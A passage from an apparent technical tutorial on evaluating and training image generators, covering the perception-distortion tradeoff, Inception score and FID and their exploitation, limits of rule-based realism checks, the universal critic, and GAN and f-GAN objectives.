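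The two goals can coincide in special cases. When black and white are equally likely and the score counts errors, a coin toss scores as well as any other answer, including always answering white, which gives the wrong distribution. Blau and Michaeli show that minimizing distortion typically doesn't guarantee the right distribution when the damage leaves the original uncertain. If several methods tie for the lowest distortion, at least one has the wrong distribution. If a single method is best and has the right distribution, an arbitrarily small change in the data or the damage can make its distribution wrong. The result covers SSIM and network-feature losses as well as pixel errors.

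Blau and Michaeli tested whether real systems were near this limit by comparing 16 programs that enlarge photographs by a factor of four. They measured distortion in six ways, including SSIM and VGG features, and estimated realism with a formula for deviations from natural image statistics. No program was best on both distortion and realism. Among those closest to the limit, the more faithful ones looked less natural, and the most realistic had nearly twice the lowest squared error. The tradeoff was weaker with distortion measures that capture what an image depicts.

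The practical response is to add a separate realism term to the loss. The image-translation system pix2pix, for example, combines a pixel loss with a discriminator. Compression systems must also balance the number of bits against distortion and realism. *An Overview of Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory* (2026) describes the theory that grew out of adding a limit on the divergence to Shannon's classical trade-off between bits and distortion.

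### The Inception score

A generator that makes pictures from random numbers has no target, so researchers rank such generators with scores for whole sets of images. The Inception score, from 2016, uses Inception v3, a network trained on 1.2 million photographs from the ImageNet collection to assign each image to one of 1,000 categories. Let p(y|x) be the probabilities the network gives to the categories y for image x, and let p(y) be the average of these over all the generated images. Then

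IS = exp( E_x[ D_KL( p(y|x) ‖ p(y) ) ] ),

where D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The logarithm of the score equals the entropy of the categories across the whole set minus the average entropy for a single image. The score is therefore high when the network is confident about each image and the images cover many categories. It can range from 1 to 1,000.

The category probabilities are learned, but people chose confidence to represent realism and coverage to represent variety. The formula doesn't use any real images. It also doesn't measure variety within a category, so a generator that produced only 1,000 pictures, one for each category, could get the maximum score.

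*A Note on the Inception Score* (Barratt and Sharma, 2018) gives an example of how the score favours exaggeration. Suppose the data are single numbers from two overlapping bell curves, centred on −1 and 1. A value near zero could belong to either curve, so a classifier can't label it with confidence. The generator that scores highest, above the true data, produces only numbers infinitely far from zero in both directions, because the classifier can label these with certainty.

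A program then optimised the score on images. For each category in turn, it calculated which way to change every pixel to make the network more confident in that category, changed the pixels slightly, and repeated this up to 100 times. Starting from random noise, it reached a score of 986, when the highest published scores were around 10. Starting from the output of a GAN trained on small photographs, it reached about 900, and the pictures looked no more natural than before.

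Nobody would submit such images as a serious result, but researchers also used the score to choose between versions of a model and to decide when to stop training. Barratt and Sharma argue that selecting models this way optimises the score too, only more slowly. They also found that two versions of Inception v3 with almost the same accuracy gave scores 11.5% apart for the same 50,000 real photographs, a gap large enough to explain some claimed improvements.

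### The Fréchet inception distance

The Fréchet inception distance does compare generated images with real ones. As *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (2022) explains, it usually takes 2,048 features per image from the layer of Inception v3 just before the categories. It then approximates the real and generated features by two multivariate Gaussians (bell curves in 2,048 dimensions) and computes the distance between them:

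FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr( Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½ ).

Here μ_r and μ_g are the mean features of the real and generated images, Σ_r and Σ_g are their covariance matrices, and Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. For a single feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations.

FID is in effect another list of statistics to match, although its features were learned through training. The list contains 2,048 means and about 2.1 million variances and covariances. These are averaged over images, whereas the texture models averaged their statistics over positions in an image.

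Matching the means and covariances of the features can miss differences that don't affect the features, as well as other differences in how the features are distributed. Suppose a feature is 0 in half of the real images and 2 in the other half, so its mean and variance are both 1. If the feature follows a bell curve with the same mean and variance in the generated images, the distance for this feature is zero, even though most of its values fall between 0 and 2, where no real image has a value.

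Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AdvFD*, showed that the features do not rule out visible faults. They trained one fixed pattern of noise only to reduce FID, then added it to every image from a finished generator. The pattern was plainly visible, yet FID fell from 3.31 to 2.56.

### Training directly on Fréchet distance

For years researchers used FID to compare generators but not to train them. A reliable estimate needs tens of thousands of images, while a training step handles at most about a thousand, too few to estimate a covariance matrix with 2,048 rows. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) confirmed that estimating the training loss from only the current batch of 1,024 images worsened FID from 3.31 to 3.84.

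They kept a running average of the features' means and covariances across batches, used that average to compute the distance, and worked out how to adjust the generator using only the newest images. With this method a small generator reached an FID of 0.81 and the largest ones 0.72, while 50,000 real ImageNet photographs reserved for testing score 1.68. FID measures agreement with the training photographs' statistics, and direct optimisation can bring that agreement closer than a fresh sample of photographs does. The lower scores therefore do not mean that the generated images are more realistic than photographs.

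Yang and colleagues also trained the small generator on features from other networks, including SigLIP, which learned from pictures with captions, and MAE, which learned by filling in hidden parts of pictures. To compare the results, they introduced a broader score, FDr⁶. It divides the Fréchet distance of the generated images by that of the reserved real photographs for each of six networks, then averages the six ratios. Real photographs score 1 by definition.

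| Images | FID (lower is better) | Inception score (higher is better) | FDr⁶ (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reserved real photographs | 1.68 | 232 | 1.00 |
| Generator before this training | 3.31 | 255 | 13.70 |
| Trained on Inception features | 0.81 | 295 | 10.81 |
| Trained on SigLIP features | 7.71 | 399 | 5.85 |
| Trained on Inception, SigLIP and MAE features | 0.94 | 308 | 4.20 |

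The three scores disagree about which generator is best, and every generator in the table has a higher Inception score than real photographs. Yang and colleagues found that the version with the lowest FID did not produce the best pictures. Training on newer features improved the structure of objects, even where FID became worse than before training.

In paired comparisons, people preferred images from the generators trained on the combined features to images from the original generators, though they still preferred real photographs to the best generator's images. Yang and colleagues recommend FDr⁶ as a more robust automatic score than FID, but not as a replacement for human judges, because it depends on the choice of networks and still uses only means and covariances.

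*Improving Medical Image Generative Models with Fréchet Distance Loss* (2026) soon extended the approach to medical images, and *Efficient Fréchet Distributional Decoder Alignment for Latent Generative Models* (2026) moved it from the generator to the decoder, which turns a compressed internal representation into pixels.

The problem returns with longer training. Gao and colleagues trained a generator on Inception features and measured its Fréchet distance using both Inception and CLIP, a network trained on captioned pictures. Between 50,000 and 75,000 training steps, the Inception distance fell by 29.4% while the CLIP distance rose by 8.5%. They call this "Fréchet hacking" and attribute it to the fixed features, because the generator corrects only the differences that those features capture.

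Gao and colleagues' remedy is to let one of the feature networks keep learning. Training alternates between changing the generator to reduce the Fréchet distance and changing the feature network to increase it, which brings out the remaining differences between real and generated images. The network could increase the distance without finding any new difference, because doubling every feature quadruples the distance. To prevent this, they rescale the features so that those of the real images have a standard mean and covariance. Without the rescaling, training became unstable and FID rose to 10.69.

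With an extra Inception network whose features could change during training, FID for the smallest generator of one type fell from 1.00 to 0.79. The average ratio for three networks not used in training fell from 8.45 to 6.03, still far from the 1.00 of real photographs. Adding the same network but keeping it frozen made the scores worse, so the gain came from letting the features change.

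## Why does a list of rules for realism stay incomplete?

Each hand-specified objective so far had gaps, which its designers usually found only after a generator produced something that scored well but looked wrong. They could then add a rule for that failure, as Portilla and Simoncelli did with their phase statistics. But there are general reasons, which apply to any kind of data, to doubt that adding rules this way would eventually make the list complete.

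### One failure outweighs many successes

In texture synthesis, one bad output can show that a list of rules is incomplete, but no number of good outputs proves the list sufficient. Portilla and Simoncelli point out that a full proof would require exhaustively sampling the images that match the statistics, for every possible texture.

If 300 outputs in a row look right, the failure rate is probably below 1%, because a generator with a higher rate would produce such a streak less than 5% of the time. But this estimate only applies to outputs drawn in the same way. The same rules may fail every time on another texture, or after more training.

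Even the disproof needs an assumption, because texture statistics describe a process, while a viewer sees a single image whose averages might be unusual by chance. Portilla and Simoncelli therefore require "practical ergodicity", which means that, with high probability, the average over a single image is within a small tolerance of the average for the process. Their program meets this condition by design because it adjusts every image to the target values, so a bad result points to a missing statistic rather than an unlucky sample.

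### Detecting known flaws is easier than withstanding a search

Suppose a checklist wrongly passes one unrealistic image in a million. It would have a 99% chance of catching every fake in a fixed collection of 10,000. But if a generator produced ten million unrealistic variations during training, about ten would pass, and training would favour those. Gradient descent finds such images much more efficiently than random variation does, because it calculates which changes improve the score.

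Which outputs the search reaches depends partly on the objective, so adding a rule also changes the outputs that the rule has to judge. Theis gives the example of image compression, where the aim is to minimise

R(z) + α d(x, x*) + β U(x).

Here z is the compressed representation, R(z) is its size in bits, x is the decoded image, x* is the original, d is the distortion, and U is a measure of how unrealistic x looks. The weights α and β set the balance between the terms. The first two terms favour small files and small errors, which often means blur, so optimisation is especially likely to produce any kind of blur that U fails to penalise.

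Coin tosses show how an output can satisfy many rules and still be fake. Hamdi and Gündüz describe tests that check the frequency of heads, or of any short pattern, and allow only about as much deviation as chance would produce. For the share of heads in a million tosses, that is about 0.05 percentage points. A forger could generate a million tosses on a computer but cap every run of heads or tails at ten tosses. This would change the frequency of any pattern of up to four tosses by less than 0.05 percentage points, so the forgery would probably pass, even though the longest run of heads in a million real tosses is usually about 20.

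Hamdi and colleagues give a general version in which the limit on run length rises as the sequence gets longer. If it rises slowly enough, the frequencies of all patterns of any fixed length approach the correct values, but a test of the longest run still eventually exposes the forgery. Sequences that people make up to look random also have runs that are too short. Hamdi and colleagues add that any theorem about what random sequences almost always do can, in principle, become another test, including theorems that nobody has discovered yet.

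### Why high probability and typicality fail

Even when we know the data distribution exactly, as with coin tosses, the common rule of preferring outputs with a high probability P(x) cannot replace the list. Theis gives the example of a coin that lands heads with probability 0.51. The most probable result of 1,000 tosses is 1,000 heads. It is about 300 million times as probable as any particular sequence of 510 heads and 490 tails, but anyone who saw it would suspect a bug. We usually see roughly 510 heads only because so many sequences have about that number.

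For continuous quantities, the ranking also depends on how we record them. Theis uses an exponential distribution, in which values near zero have the highest density. If we record e^(−x) instead of x, every possible value has the same density, although the underlying process hasn't changed.

Typicality requires an ordinary probability instead of a high one. In its usual form, it requires the gap

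|−log P(x) − H|

to be small, where H is the entropy, or the average of −log P(x) over real data. This is close to a necessary condition, because long sequences of real data almost always meet it. It also rejects the 1,000 heads from the biased coin, for which −log₂ P(x) is about 971, while the entropy is almost 1,000. But with a fair coin, −log₂ P(x) is exactly 1,000 for every sequence, so the rule accepts them all, including 1,000 heads.

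Theis gives a similar example for images. If the data consist of independent pixel values drawn from a bell curve, realistic samples look like noise. Optimising a photograph for typicality would only adjust its contrast, so the picture would still be visible.

A stricter version requires each value to occur with the right frequency. As Hamdi and colleagues note, a sequence that strictly alternates heads and tails meets this requirement for a fair coin. When Theis applies it to a single whole image, the measure becomes 2 − 2P(x), which again favours high probability. Theis argues that probability and typicality both describe what to expect if the output came from the data distribution, when the question is whether it did.

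### The cost of adding tests

Suppose we test whether a sequence of 1,000 flips came from a fair coin by counting heads. We would reject a sequence of all heads, because that total is extremely improbable, but not one that alternates between heads and tails. We might then add a test for alternation and reject that sequence too, because its probability is only about 2^(−1000). But every other sequence is about as improbable, and Theis points out that if we added a test for each one, we would reject them all.

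A longer list of tests can also reject more real sequences. If each test wrongly rejects 1% of real sequences and the tests are independent, 63% of real sequences fail at least one of 100 tests. To bring the total back to about 1%, each test has to be about 100 times less likely to reject a real sequence, an adjustment called the Bonferroni correction. Each test then misses more fakes.

Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen (2025), in *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?*, use this idea to explain why a thousand zeros are suspicious when other sequences of 1,000 bits are equally improbable. The zeros have a short description. There are only about 2^C events with descriptions of C bits or fewer, so noticing one of them is roughly like having run 2^C tests. The corrected strength of the evidence is

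2^C(A) · Pr(A),

where A is the event, C(A) is the length of its shortest description, and smaller values are stronger evidence. An event with a 100-bit description and a probability of 2^(−1000) gives 2^(−900). Most sequences of 1,000 tosses take about 1,000 bits to describe, which cancels their improbability completely.

### Yellott's theorem on images

Images show the same problem in an extreme form. *Implications of triple correlation uniqueness for texture statistics and the Julesz conjecture* (Yellott, 1993) considers all the third-order statistics of an image. For a black-and-white image, each statistic measures how often all three corners of a triangle of fixed shape and orientation land on black when the triangle is dropped at a random position. Yellott proves that two finite images that agree for every possible triangle are identical, apart from a possible shift in position. The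 result also covers images with any finite number of colours.

A row of four pixels shows what triples add to pairs. Compare the row black, black, white, black with its mirror image, black, white, black, black. In both rows, one pair of black pixels is one place apart, another is two places apart, and another is three places apart, so all the pair statistics agree. But only the first row has a black pixel with others one and three places to its right. More generally, pair statistics determine the strength of each wave in the Fourier description of a black-and-white image, but not how the waves line up. Triples determine both, except for the position of the whole image. (This also means that Landy and Graham's claim about exact pair statistics is too strong, since they don't always single out one image.)

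The theorem doesn't contradict Julesz's even and odd grids, which share their third-order statistics only on average over many grids. Yellott measured individual 50 × 50 pixel samples and found their statistics were far from identical. In *Texture perception*, Landy repeats this objection to the original counterexamples.

If a list contains every third-order statistic of one photograph of gravel and requires an exact match, it rejects every other photograph of gravel. It never accepts an unrealistic image, but the generator can only copy the original photograph.

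In practice, a list of rules would allow approximate matches, which the theorem does not cover. Yellott's examples suggest that the right tolerance would be hard to choose. In samples of 10 × 10 pixels, people can't immediately tell odd grids from coin-toss noise, although the third-order statistics differ greatly. At 50 × 50 pixels, these statistics are much closer, yet the two textures are easy to tell apart.

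### Could a finite list be enough for human viewers?

Most uses of generated images don't require them to pass every conceivable test. People have limited perception, so a list could be mathematically incomplete and still include everything a viewer would notice.

Julesz's hypothesis, in the general form that Portilla and Simoncelli give, is that there is a set of statistics φ₁, …, φ_N such that if two processes have the same average value for every φ_k, people cannot tell their images apart under fixed viewing conditions. Julesz's counterexamples ruled out particular sets, such as the statistics of pixel pairs, but left open whether another set would work.

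There is good evidence that people miss a lot in images. Julesz's viewers overlooked a repeated dot pattern. In Yellott's example, an even and an odd grid that start from the same coin tosses have the same colour in three quarters of their pixels, and some of their statistics are strongly correlated. People tell them apart as easily as two unrelated grids, so they apparently don't notice the correlation. The most direct evidence is that Portilla and Simoncelli could imitate a wide range of textures with only 710 numbers, and most of the imitations resembled the originals at a glance.

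Nobody has found a list of rules known to be sufficient for realism. The visual system is finite, so some finite description of what it registers presumably exists. But that description might be as complicated as a simulation of the visual system, in which case people could not write it down as a checklist.

The phrase "fixed viewing conditions" also leaves out much of how people look at generated images. Participants in many experiments made rapid judgements, whereas someone looking at a generated portrait can zoom in, compare it with others, and learn what to look for, while a fixed list stays the same. Most of this evidence also concerns textures, where the arrangement of the parts matters much less than it does in a face. A short list could plausibly be enough for textures seen at a glance, but there is no comparable evidence for photographs inspected closely.

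### The universal critic

Instead of a longer list, Theis proposes a single measure that includes every test a computer could perform, with a penalty for complicated tests. He calls it the universal critic:

U(x) = −log P(x) − K(x).

A high U(x) indicates an unrealistic output. With logarithms in base 2, −log P(x) is the number of bits that an ideal code for the data distribution P would use for x. K(x), the Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x. U(x) is therefore the number of bits saved by describing x with that program instead of the code for P. A large saving means that x has some regularity that P does not explain.

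For a million tosses of a fair coin, the first term of U is 1,000,000 for every sequence. Real tosses usually have no description much shorter than that, so U is close to zero or negative. A very short program can print a million heads, so U for that sequence is close to a million. In the forger's sequence, the toss after every run of ten is certain, which shortens the description by one bit. This happens about 1,000 times, so U is roughly 1,000 minus the length of the instructions for the rule.

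K(x) also depends on the programming language, though changing the language shifts it by at most a constant. Bauwens and colleagues suggest, by a rough analogy with the size of early interpreters, that such constants might be 10,000 to 100,000 bits. That would far exceed the forger's 1,000 bits, so the measure is most informative for long outputs or large regularities.

To see why the critic covers other tests, Theis uses the relation K(x) = −log S(x), which holds up to a constant, with

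S(x) = Σ π_n Q_n(x).

The Q_n are all the probability distributions that a program can compute, each of them a possible explanation of where x came from. (The technical definition also includes some that a program can only approximate from below.) Each has a positive weight π_n, which can be larger for simpler explanations. A sum of positive terms is at least as large as any one of them, so for any particular explanation Q with weight π_Q,

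U(x) ≥ log(Q(x)/P(x)) − log(1/π_Q).

The first term on the right compares how probable x is under the two explanations. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, this comparison gives the most powerful test of P against Q for a given rate of false alarms. Hamdi and colleagues show that every critic satisfying a general limit on false alarms, including those that check the share of heads or the longest run, can be written in this form. The universal critic's score is therefore at least that of any computable test minus a constant that depends on the test but not on x. Hamdi and colleagues note that the formula strictly needs an adjustment for length to cover sequences of every length.

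The constant log(1/π_Q) prevents the tests from rejecting everything. A test for alternation is simple, so its constant is small, but a test for one arbitrary sequence of a million tosses takes about a million bits to specify, which cancels the evidence against that sequence. The limit on false alarms also holds for the combined measure, so a real output scores m or more with probability at most 2^(−m).

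For a generator that replays memorised photographs, the constant is about the size of its training set, so the critic does not flag a single output. If the critic scores B outputs together, the constant is counted only once, or 1/B of it per output, so with enough outputs the critic detects the memorisation.

### Why nobody can compute it

Finding K(x) requires knowing which of the shorter programs eventually output x. Some programs run forever, and no general method can identify them all in advance. If a program outputs x, K(x) is at most that program's length, but failing to find a shorter one doesn't prove that none exists.

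Bauwens and colleagues state the stronger result that no computable function stays within a constant of the Kolmogorov complexity, and that any computable lower bound on it never exceeds some fixed value. So a computer can sometimes prove that an output is unrealistic by finding a short description, but beyond a certain length it can't prove that no such description exists.

If a program can check every rule on a list, the list is a computable test. When P is also computable, no such list, however long, can match the universal critic to within a constant. This result applies to outputs of unlimited length. For images of one fixed size, a finite table could in principle store every correct score, but it would be too large to build.

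An uncomputable critic can still be useful in proofs. Hamdi and colleagues show that certain image-compression schemes would satisfy the universal critic and therefore every weaker critic, including a human viewer. The schemes do not need to calculate K(x), since only the critic would use it.

### Compressed length as a stand-in

A practical substitute for K(x) is the size of x after lossless compression, for example as a PNG file. Theis reports that Serrà and colleagues tried this in 2020 to solve a puzzle in outlier detection. Generative models trained on one set of images sometimes gave a higher probability to images from a different set. The problem almost disappeared when they used

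−log P(x) − C(x),

where C(x) is the compressed size.

Suppose a model trained on photographs uses 6,000 bits to encode a new photograph and 3,000 to encode a plain drawing. Probability alone would rank the drawing as more realistic, because it takes fewer bits. If PNG uses 9,000 bits for the photograph and 1,000 for the drawing, subtracting PNG's count from the model's gives scores of −3,000 for the photograph and +2,000 for the drawing. The higher score correctly marks the drawing as the outlier.

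*Adjusted Kolmogorov Complexity of Binary Words with Empirical Entropy Normalization* (2025) uses compressed length to test whether a sequence is random. It compares the compressed length with the sequence length multiplied by the entropy of the observed symbol frequencies, instead of with −log P(x), and rejects randomness when the compressed length is smaller by more than a chosen margin. This works without knowing a coin's bias, but it mainly checks the order of the symbols, so a sequence of all heads passes because its entropy is zero.

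Hamdi and colleagues point out that any lossless compressor in which no codeword begins with another gives a valid critic with the same limit on false alarms. But a compressor finds only the regularities it was designed or trained to find. A short program can print a million binary digits of π, yet an ordinary compressor treats them as random. Bauwens and colleagues tentatively suggest that large language models could provide a broader estimate of how easily something can be described, though people would still have to agree on which model and training data to use.

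Compressed size has proved useful for detecting outliers in fixed collections, which is easier than training a generator. Training would require a version of the measure that changes smoothly as the pixels change. Theis leaves open what that version would look like and whether it would be robust enough for optimisation.

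## How does a discriminator learn the objective from examples?

Nobody has the probabilities needed to compare two distributions of photographs directly, but a classifier can make the comparison using only samples.

### Estimating a ratio with a classifier

In the earlier example, 50% of the real portraits and 90% of the generated ones show a smile. If we mix 1,000 of each, 500 of the 1,400 smiling portraits are real, as are 500 of the 600 unsmiling ones. A classifier that learns the probability that a portrait is real should therefore output about 0.36 for a smiling portrait and 0.83 for an unsmiling one. The corresponding odds are 500 to 900, or about 0.56, and 500 to 100, or 5. These equal the probability of each expression among real portraits divided by its probability among generated ones, 0.5/0.9 and 0.5/0.1.

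Mohamed and Lakshminarayanan (2016), in *Learning in Implicit Generative Models*, derive the general rule from Bayes' theorem. With p(x) for the real process and q(x) for the generator, as before, let D(x) be the classifier's probability that x is real. If the classifier is accurate and half of its training examples are real, then

p(x)/q(x) = D(x)/(1 − D(x)).

With other proportions, the odds need a correction. For instance, if there are twice as many generated examples as real ones, we have to double the odds.

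*Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (2020) explains that estimating the ratio is easier than estimating p and q separately, because you can know the ratio without knowing p or q. In the example, the classifier only has to learn about smiles, because everything else about a face is equally common in both sets and cancels out. *Learning density ratios in causal inference using Bregman-Riesz regression* (2025) uses the method outside image generation, to estimate ratios with ordinary classification software.

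### Forerunners and a dispute over credit

The idea of training a generative model with a classifier is older than the GAN. In 2007 Zhuowen Tu proposed building a model from a sequence of classifiers, each of which learns to separate real data from samples from the model built so far. Noise-contrastive estimation, from 2010, trains a model to distinguish real data from noise with a known distribution.

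*Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014), which introduced GANs, describes two limits of noise-contrastive estimation. The method needs a formula for the model's probabilities, which a network that only turns random numbers into images doesn't provide. It also uses fixed noise, which becomes too easy to recognise once the model is roughly right about even a small subset of the variables, so learning slows dramatically.

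In *Generative Adversarial Networks are Special Cases of Artificial Curiosity (1990)*, Schmidhuber (2019) claims to have introduced the competition between two networks. In his 1990 work on artificial curiosity, one network chooses actions and another predicts their effects. The predictor learns to reduce its errors, while the first network learns to increase them. Schmidhuber turns this into a GAN by limiting each trial to a single action, outputting an image. He also replaces a fixed share of these images with real ones and has the predictor guess whether each image belongs to the training set.

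An earlier argument concerned another of Schmidhuber's methods, predictability minimization (PM), in which a network learns to encode data so that a second network can't predict any part of the code from the other parts. In a published review of *Generative Adversarial Nets* for the NIPS conference, an anonymous reviewer asked whether the new method should be called "inverse PM". Goodfellow and colleagues replied that PM gives each network its own objective, while the two networks in a GAN compete over a single quantity. In the published paper, they add that this competition alone is enough to train a GAN, whereas in PM it only supports some other task. They also claim that PM isn't a minimax game, in which each side minimizes what the other maximizes, but Schmidhuber disputes this.

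That reply doesn't address artificial curiosity, which contained the general form of the competition. But to derive GANs from it, Schmidhuber has to add real examples and the question of whether an input is real or generated. These additions make a GAN's second network a measure of realism.

### The two-player objective

A GAN's generator G turns a list of random numbers z into an image G(z). The discriminator D takes an image and outputs a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the image is real. Goodfellow and colleagues train both on one quantity:

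V(D, G) = E_x[log D(x)] + E_z[log(1 − D(G(z)))].

The first term is an average over real images x, and the second is an average over random inputs z. Training the discriminator raises V by pushing its outputs up for real images and down for generated ones. Training the generator lowers V. The generator affects only the second term, which it lowers by producing images that the discriminator gives a high probability of being real.

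The logarithm penalizes confident mistakes heavily. If the discriminator outputs 0.99 for a generated image, that image contributes log 0.01, or about −4.6, compared with −0.7 for an output of 0.5. (Logarithms here are natural, so divergences are in units called nats.) The average is highest when the output for each kind of image equals the fraction of images of that kind that are real, so exaggerated outputs lower it.

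Training alternates between the two networks:

1. Draw a batch of random inputs and run the generator on them.
2. Draw an equally large batch of real images from the training set.
3. Change the discriminator's parameters slightly in the direction that raises V on these two batches.
4. Repeat the first three steps k times. Goodfellow and colleagues used k = 1, the cheapest option.
5. Draw new random inputs, and change the generator's parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the average of log(1 − D(G(z))).
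6. Start again from the first step.

Training the discriminator to completion before every change to the generator would take too much computation, and the discriminator would overfit a limited training set. Goodfellow and colleagues instead rely on the generator changing slowly enough for the discriminator to stay close to its optimum.

In the fifth step, the generator gets more information than a single score per image. Backpropagation, the standard method for computing how a network's output depends on its parameters, calculates how a small change to each pixel would change the discriminator's output, and then how each of the generator's parameters affects those pixels. If slightly darker pixels along the jaw would make the discriminator score a portrait as more real, the update adjusts the generator's parameters to darken them.

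The generator never receives a real image and learns about real images only through the discriminator. Goodfellow and colleagues suggest that this may be an advantage, since parts of the training images don't get copied directly into the generator's parameters. The method requires outputs that can change by small amounts, so it does not apply directly to text, where one word cannot shift slightly towards another.

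### The best discriminator and the divergence it measures

Suppose the generator stays fixed while the discriminator reaches its best possible values. For each image x, the discriminator's output y contributes

p(x) log y + q(x) log(1 − y)

to V. The slope of this expression is p(x)/y − q(x)/(1 − y), which is zero at y = p(x)/(p(x) + q(x)). The optimal discriminator is therefore

D*(x) = p(x)/(p(x) + q(x)).

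This equals the share of real portraits in the mixture, so in the example D* is about 0.36 for smiling portraits and 0.83 for unsmiling ones.

Putting D* back into V gives the loss that the generator faces:

Σ p(x) log[p(x)/(p(x) + q(x))] + Σ q(x) log[q(x)/(p(x) + q(x))].

Now let m be the average of the two distributions, m(x) = ½p(x) + ½q(x), so that p(x) + q(x) = 2m(x). Taking the 2 out of each logarithm subtracts log 2 from each sum, which leaves

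−log 4 + D_KL(p ‖ m) + D_KL(q ‖ m) = −log 4 + 2 JS(p, q).

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the mean of the Kullback–Leibler divergences of p and q from m. It is 0 when p and q are identical and has a maximum of log 2, about 0.69 nats, when they never produce the same image. A generator that minimises V against an optimal discriminator therefore minimises this divergence. The minimum is at q = p, where D* is ½ for every image.

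For the portraits, p = (0.5, 0.5), q = (0.9, 0.1) and m = (0.7, 0.3). The two Kullback–Leibler divergences are

0.5 log(0.5/0.7) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.3) ≈ 0.087

0.9 log(0.9/0.7) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.3) ≈ 0.116.

Their mean is about 0.10 nats. V at the optimal discriminator is −1.18, which is twice that divergence above −log 4, or −1.39.

Goodfellow and colleagues also proved that q converges to p if the discriminator reaches its optimum at every step and training makes small updates directly to q. A NIPS reviewer objected that this "says nothing about realistic situations", because training changes a network's parameters, and V need not have a single minimum as a function of those parameters. In the published paper, Goodfellow and colleagues conceded that the proofs don't apply to networks and cited the good results instead. The evidence in 2014 was modest. On handwritten digits, the GAN scored 225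 on an estimate of how well its samples covered the test images, against 214 for the next best method. On faces it scored 2,057, below the best method's 2,110. They warned that the estimate was unreliable for high-dimensional data such as images.

### When the discriminator is too good

The derivation suggests making the discriminator as good as possible before each change to the generator, but in practice that can leave the generator with almost nothing to learn from.

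Early in training, generated images are obviously fake, so the discriminator gives each one a probability D of being real that is close to 0. It computes an unrestricted number v and converts it to D = 1/(1 + e^(−v)). The slope of the generator's loss, log(1 − D), with respect to v is −D, so when D is 0.01 the slope is only −0.01. The generator therefore learns less from worse images, a problem called the vanishing gradient.

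Goodfellow and colleagues recommended a different loss for the generator, −log D(G(z)), which also falls as D rises. Its slope with respect to v is −(1 − D), or −0.99 when D is 0.01, so the signal is 99 times as strong as with the original loss. It is called the non-saturating loss and became one of the most widely used. *Score-of-Mixture Training* (2025) writes both losses in terms of the probability ratio r = p(x)/q(x), as −log(1 + r) for the original and log(1 + 1/r) for the non-saturating loss. As r approaches zero, the original loss levels off at zero while the non-saturating loss keeps rising.

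Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, showed that the problem can also occur later in training. A generator that turns 100 random numbers into an image of thousands of pixels can vary its output in at most 100 independent ways, so its images form a very thin surface within the space of all possible images. Real photographs probably lie on or near a thin surface too. Two such surfaces hardly ever overlap much, so some discriminator can separate them perfectly while its output stays constant around almost every image.

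To test this, they trained a GAN for 1, 10 and 25 passes through the data, froze the generator, and trained a new discriminator from scratch. The discriminator sometimes reached 100% accuracy in fewer than 50 steps, even though the generator trained for 25 passes produced very good samples. With the original loss, the generator's gradient shrank quickly as the discriminator improved, in one case by five orders of magnitude after 4,000 steps.

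The Jensen–Shannon divergence can stay constant even as generated examples get closer to real ones. Suppose that real examples are points on a vertical line and generated ones are points on a parallel line. The lines share no points, so the divergence is log 2 whether the gap is a metre or a millimetre, and the loss doesn't fall until the lines coincide. Arjovsky and Bottou suggest adding random noise to both real and generated images, which spreads out both distributions so that they overlap and the divergence falls gradually. They also discuss the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the generated points would have to move to match the real distribution. For the two lines, it equals the gap.

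The altered loss avoids the flat region but has its own problems. When the discriminator came close to its optimum, Arjovsky and Bottou found that the gradients became large and noisy, and that following them noticeably reduced the quality of the samples. They also proved that, with an optimal discriminator, the altered loss moves the generator as if it were minimising

D_KL(q ‖ p) − 2 JS(p, q).

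They considered the minus sign a fault, because the second term pushes the distributions apart. But *Non-saturating GAN training as divergence minimization* (Shannon, Battenberg and colleagues, 2020) showed that training with the altered loss approximately minimises a proper divergence, D_KL(m ‖ p), where m is again the average of p and q. Expanding the definitions shows that Arjovsky and Bottou's expression is exactly twice this divergence, so the expression can't be negative and is zero only when the distributions match. For the portraits, both calculations give 0.16.

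The altered loss therefore changes what the generator minimises as well as the strength of its training signal. The new divergence penalises the generator more for producing unrealistic images than for failing to produce some kinds of realistic ones, which contributes to mode collapse.

### The same method for other divergences

Nowozin, Cseke and Tomioka (2016), in *f-GAN*, extended adversarial training to a whole family of measures called f-divergences. Each has the form

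D_f(p ‖ q) = Σ q(x) f(p(x)/q(x)),

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. The choice f(u) = u log u gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and f(u) = ½|u − 1| gives the total variation distance.

The calculation uses a second function, the convex conjugate f*(t), which is the largest value of ut − f(u) over all u. By this definition, f(u) is at least ut − f*(t) for every u and t. Now let T(x) be the output of a network for image x. Setting u = p(x)/q(x) and t = T(x), multiplying by q(x) and adding up over all images gives

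D_f(p ‖ q) ≥ E_p[T(x)] − E_q[f*(T(x))].

The right-hand side contains only an average over real images and an average over generated ones, so samples are enough to estimate it. Training the network T to raise this value tightens the bound. The bound becomes exact when T(x) equals f′(p(x)/q(x)), the slope of f at the probability ratio. Training the generator lowers the same value. The original GAN objective is the case T = log D, for which f*(T) is −log(1 − D).

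This bound also explains why an observer's accuracy gave a lower bound on the total variation distance. If T is ½ when the observer answers "real" and −½ when the observer answers "generated", the right-hand side equals twice the observer's accuracy minus 1.

The method gives a lower bound on the divergence, so an imperfect discriminator makes the distributions look more alike than they are. If a half-trained discriminator outputs 0.4 for smiling portraits and 0.7 for unsmiling ones, V implies a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.085, below the true 0.102. A generator can lower its loss either by getting closer to the data or by differing from it in ways the discriminator misses.

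The choice of divergence matters most when the generator can't match the data exactly. With a perfect match, every divergence would be zero, so the choice would not affect the answer. Nowozin and colleagues trained a generator to imitate a mixture of several bell curves when it could produce only one. The best single curve was centred at 1.01 under the Kullback–Leibler divergence and at 1.58 under the version with p and q swapped. Adversarial training came close to both, at 1.03 and 1.56.

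### An objective that changes with the generator

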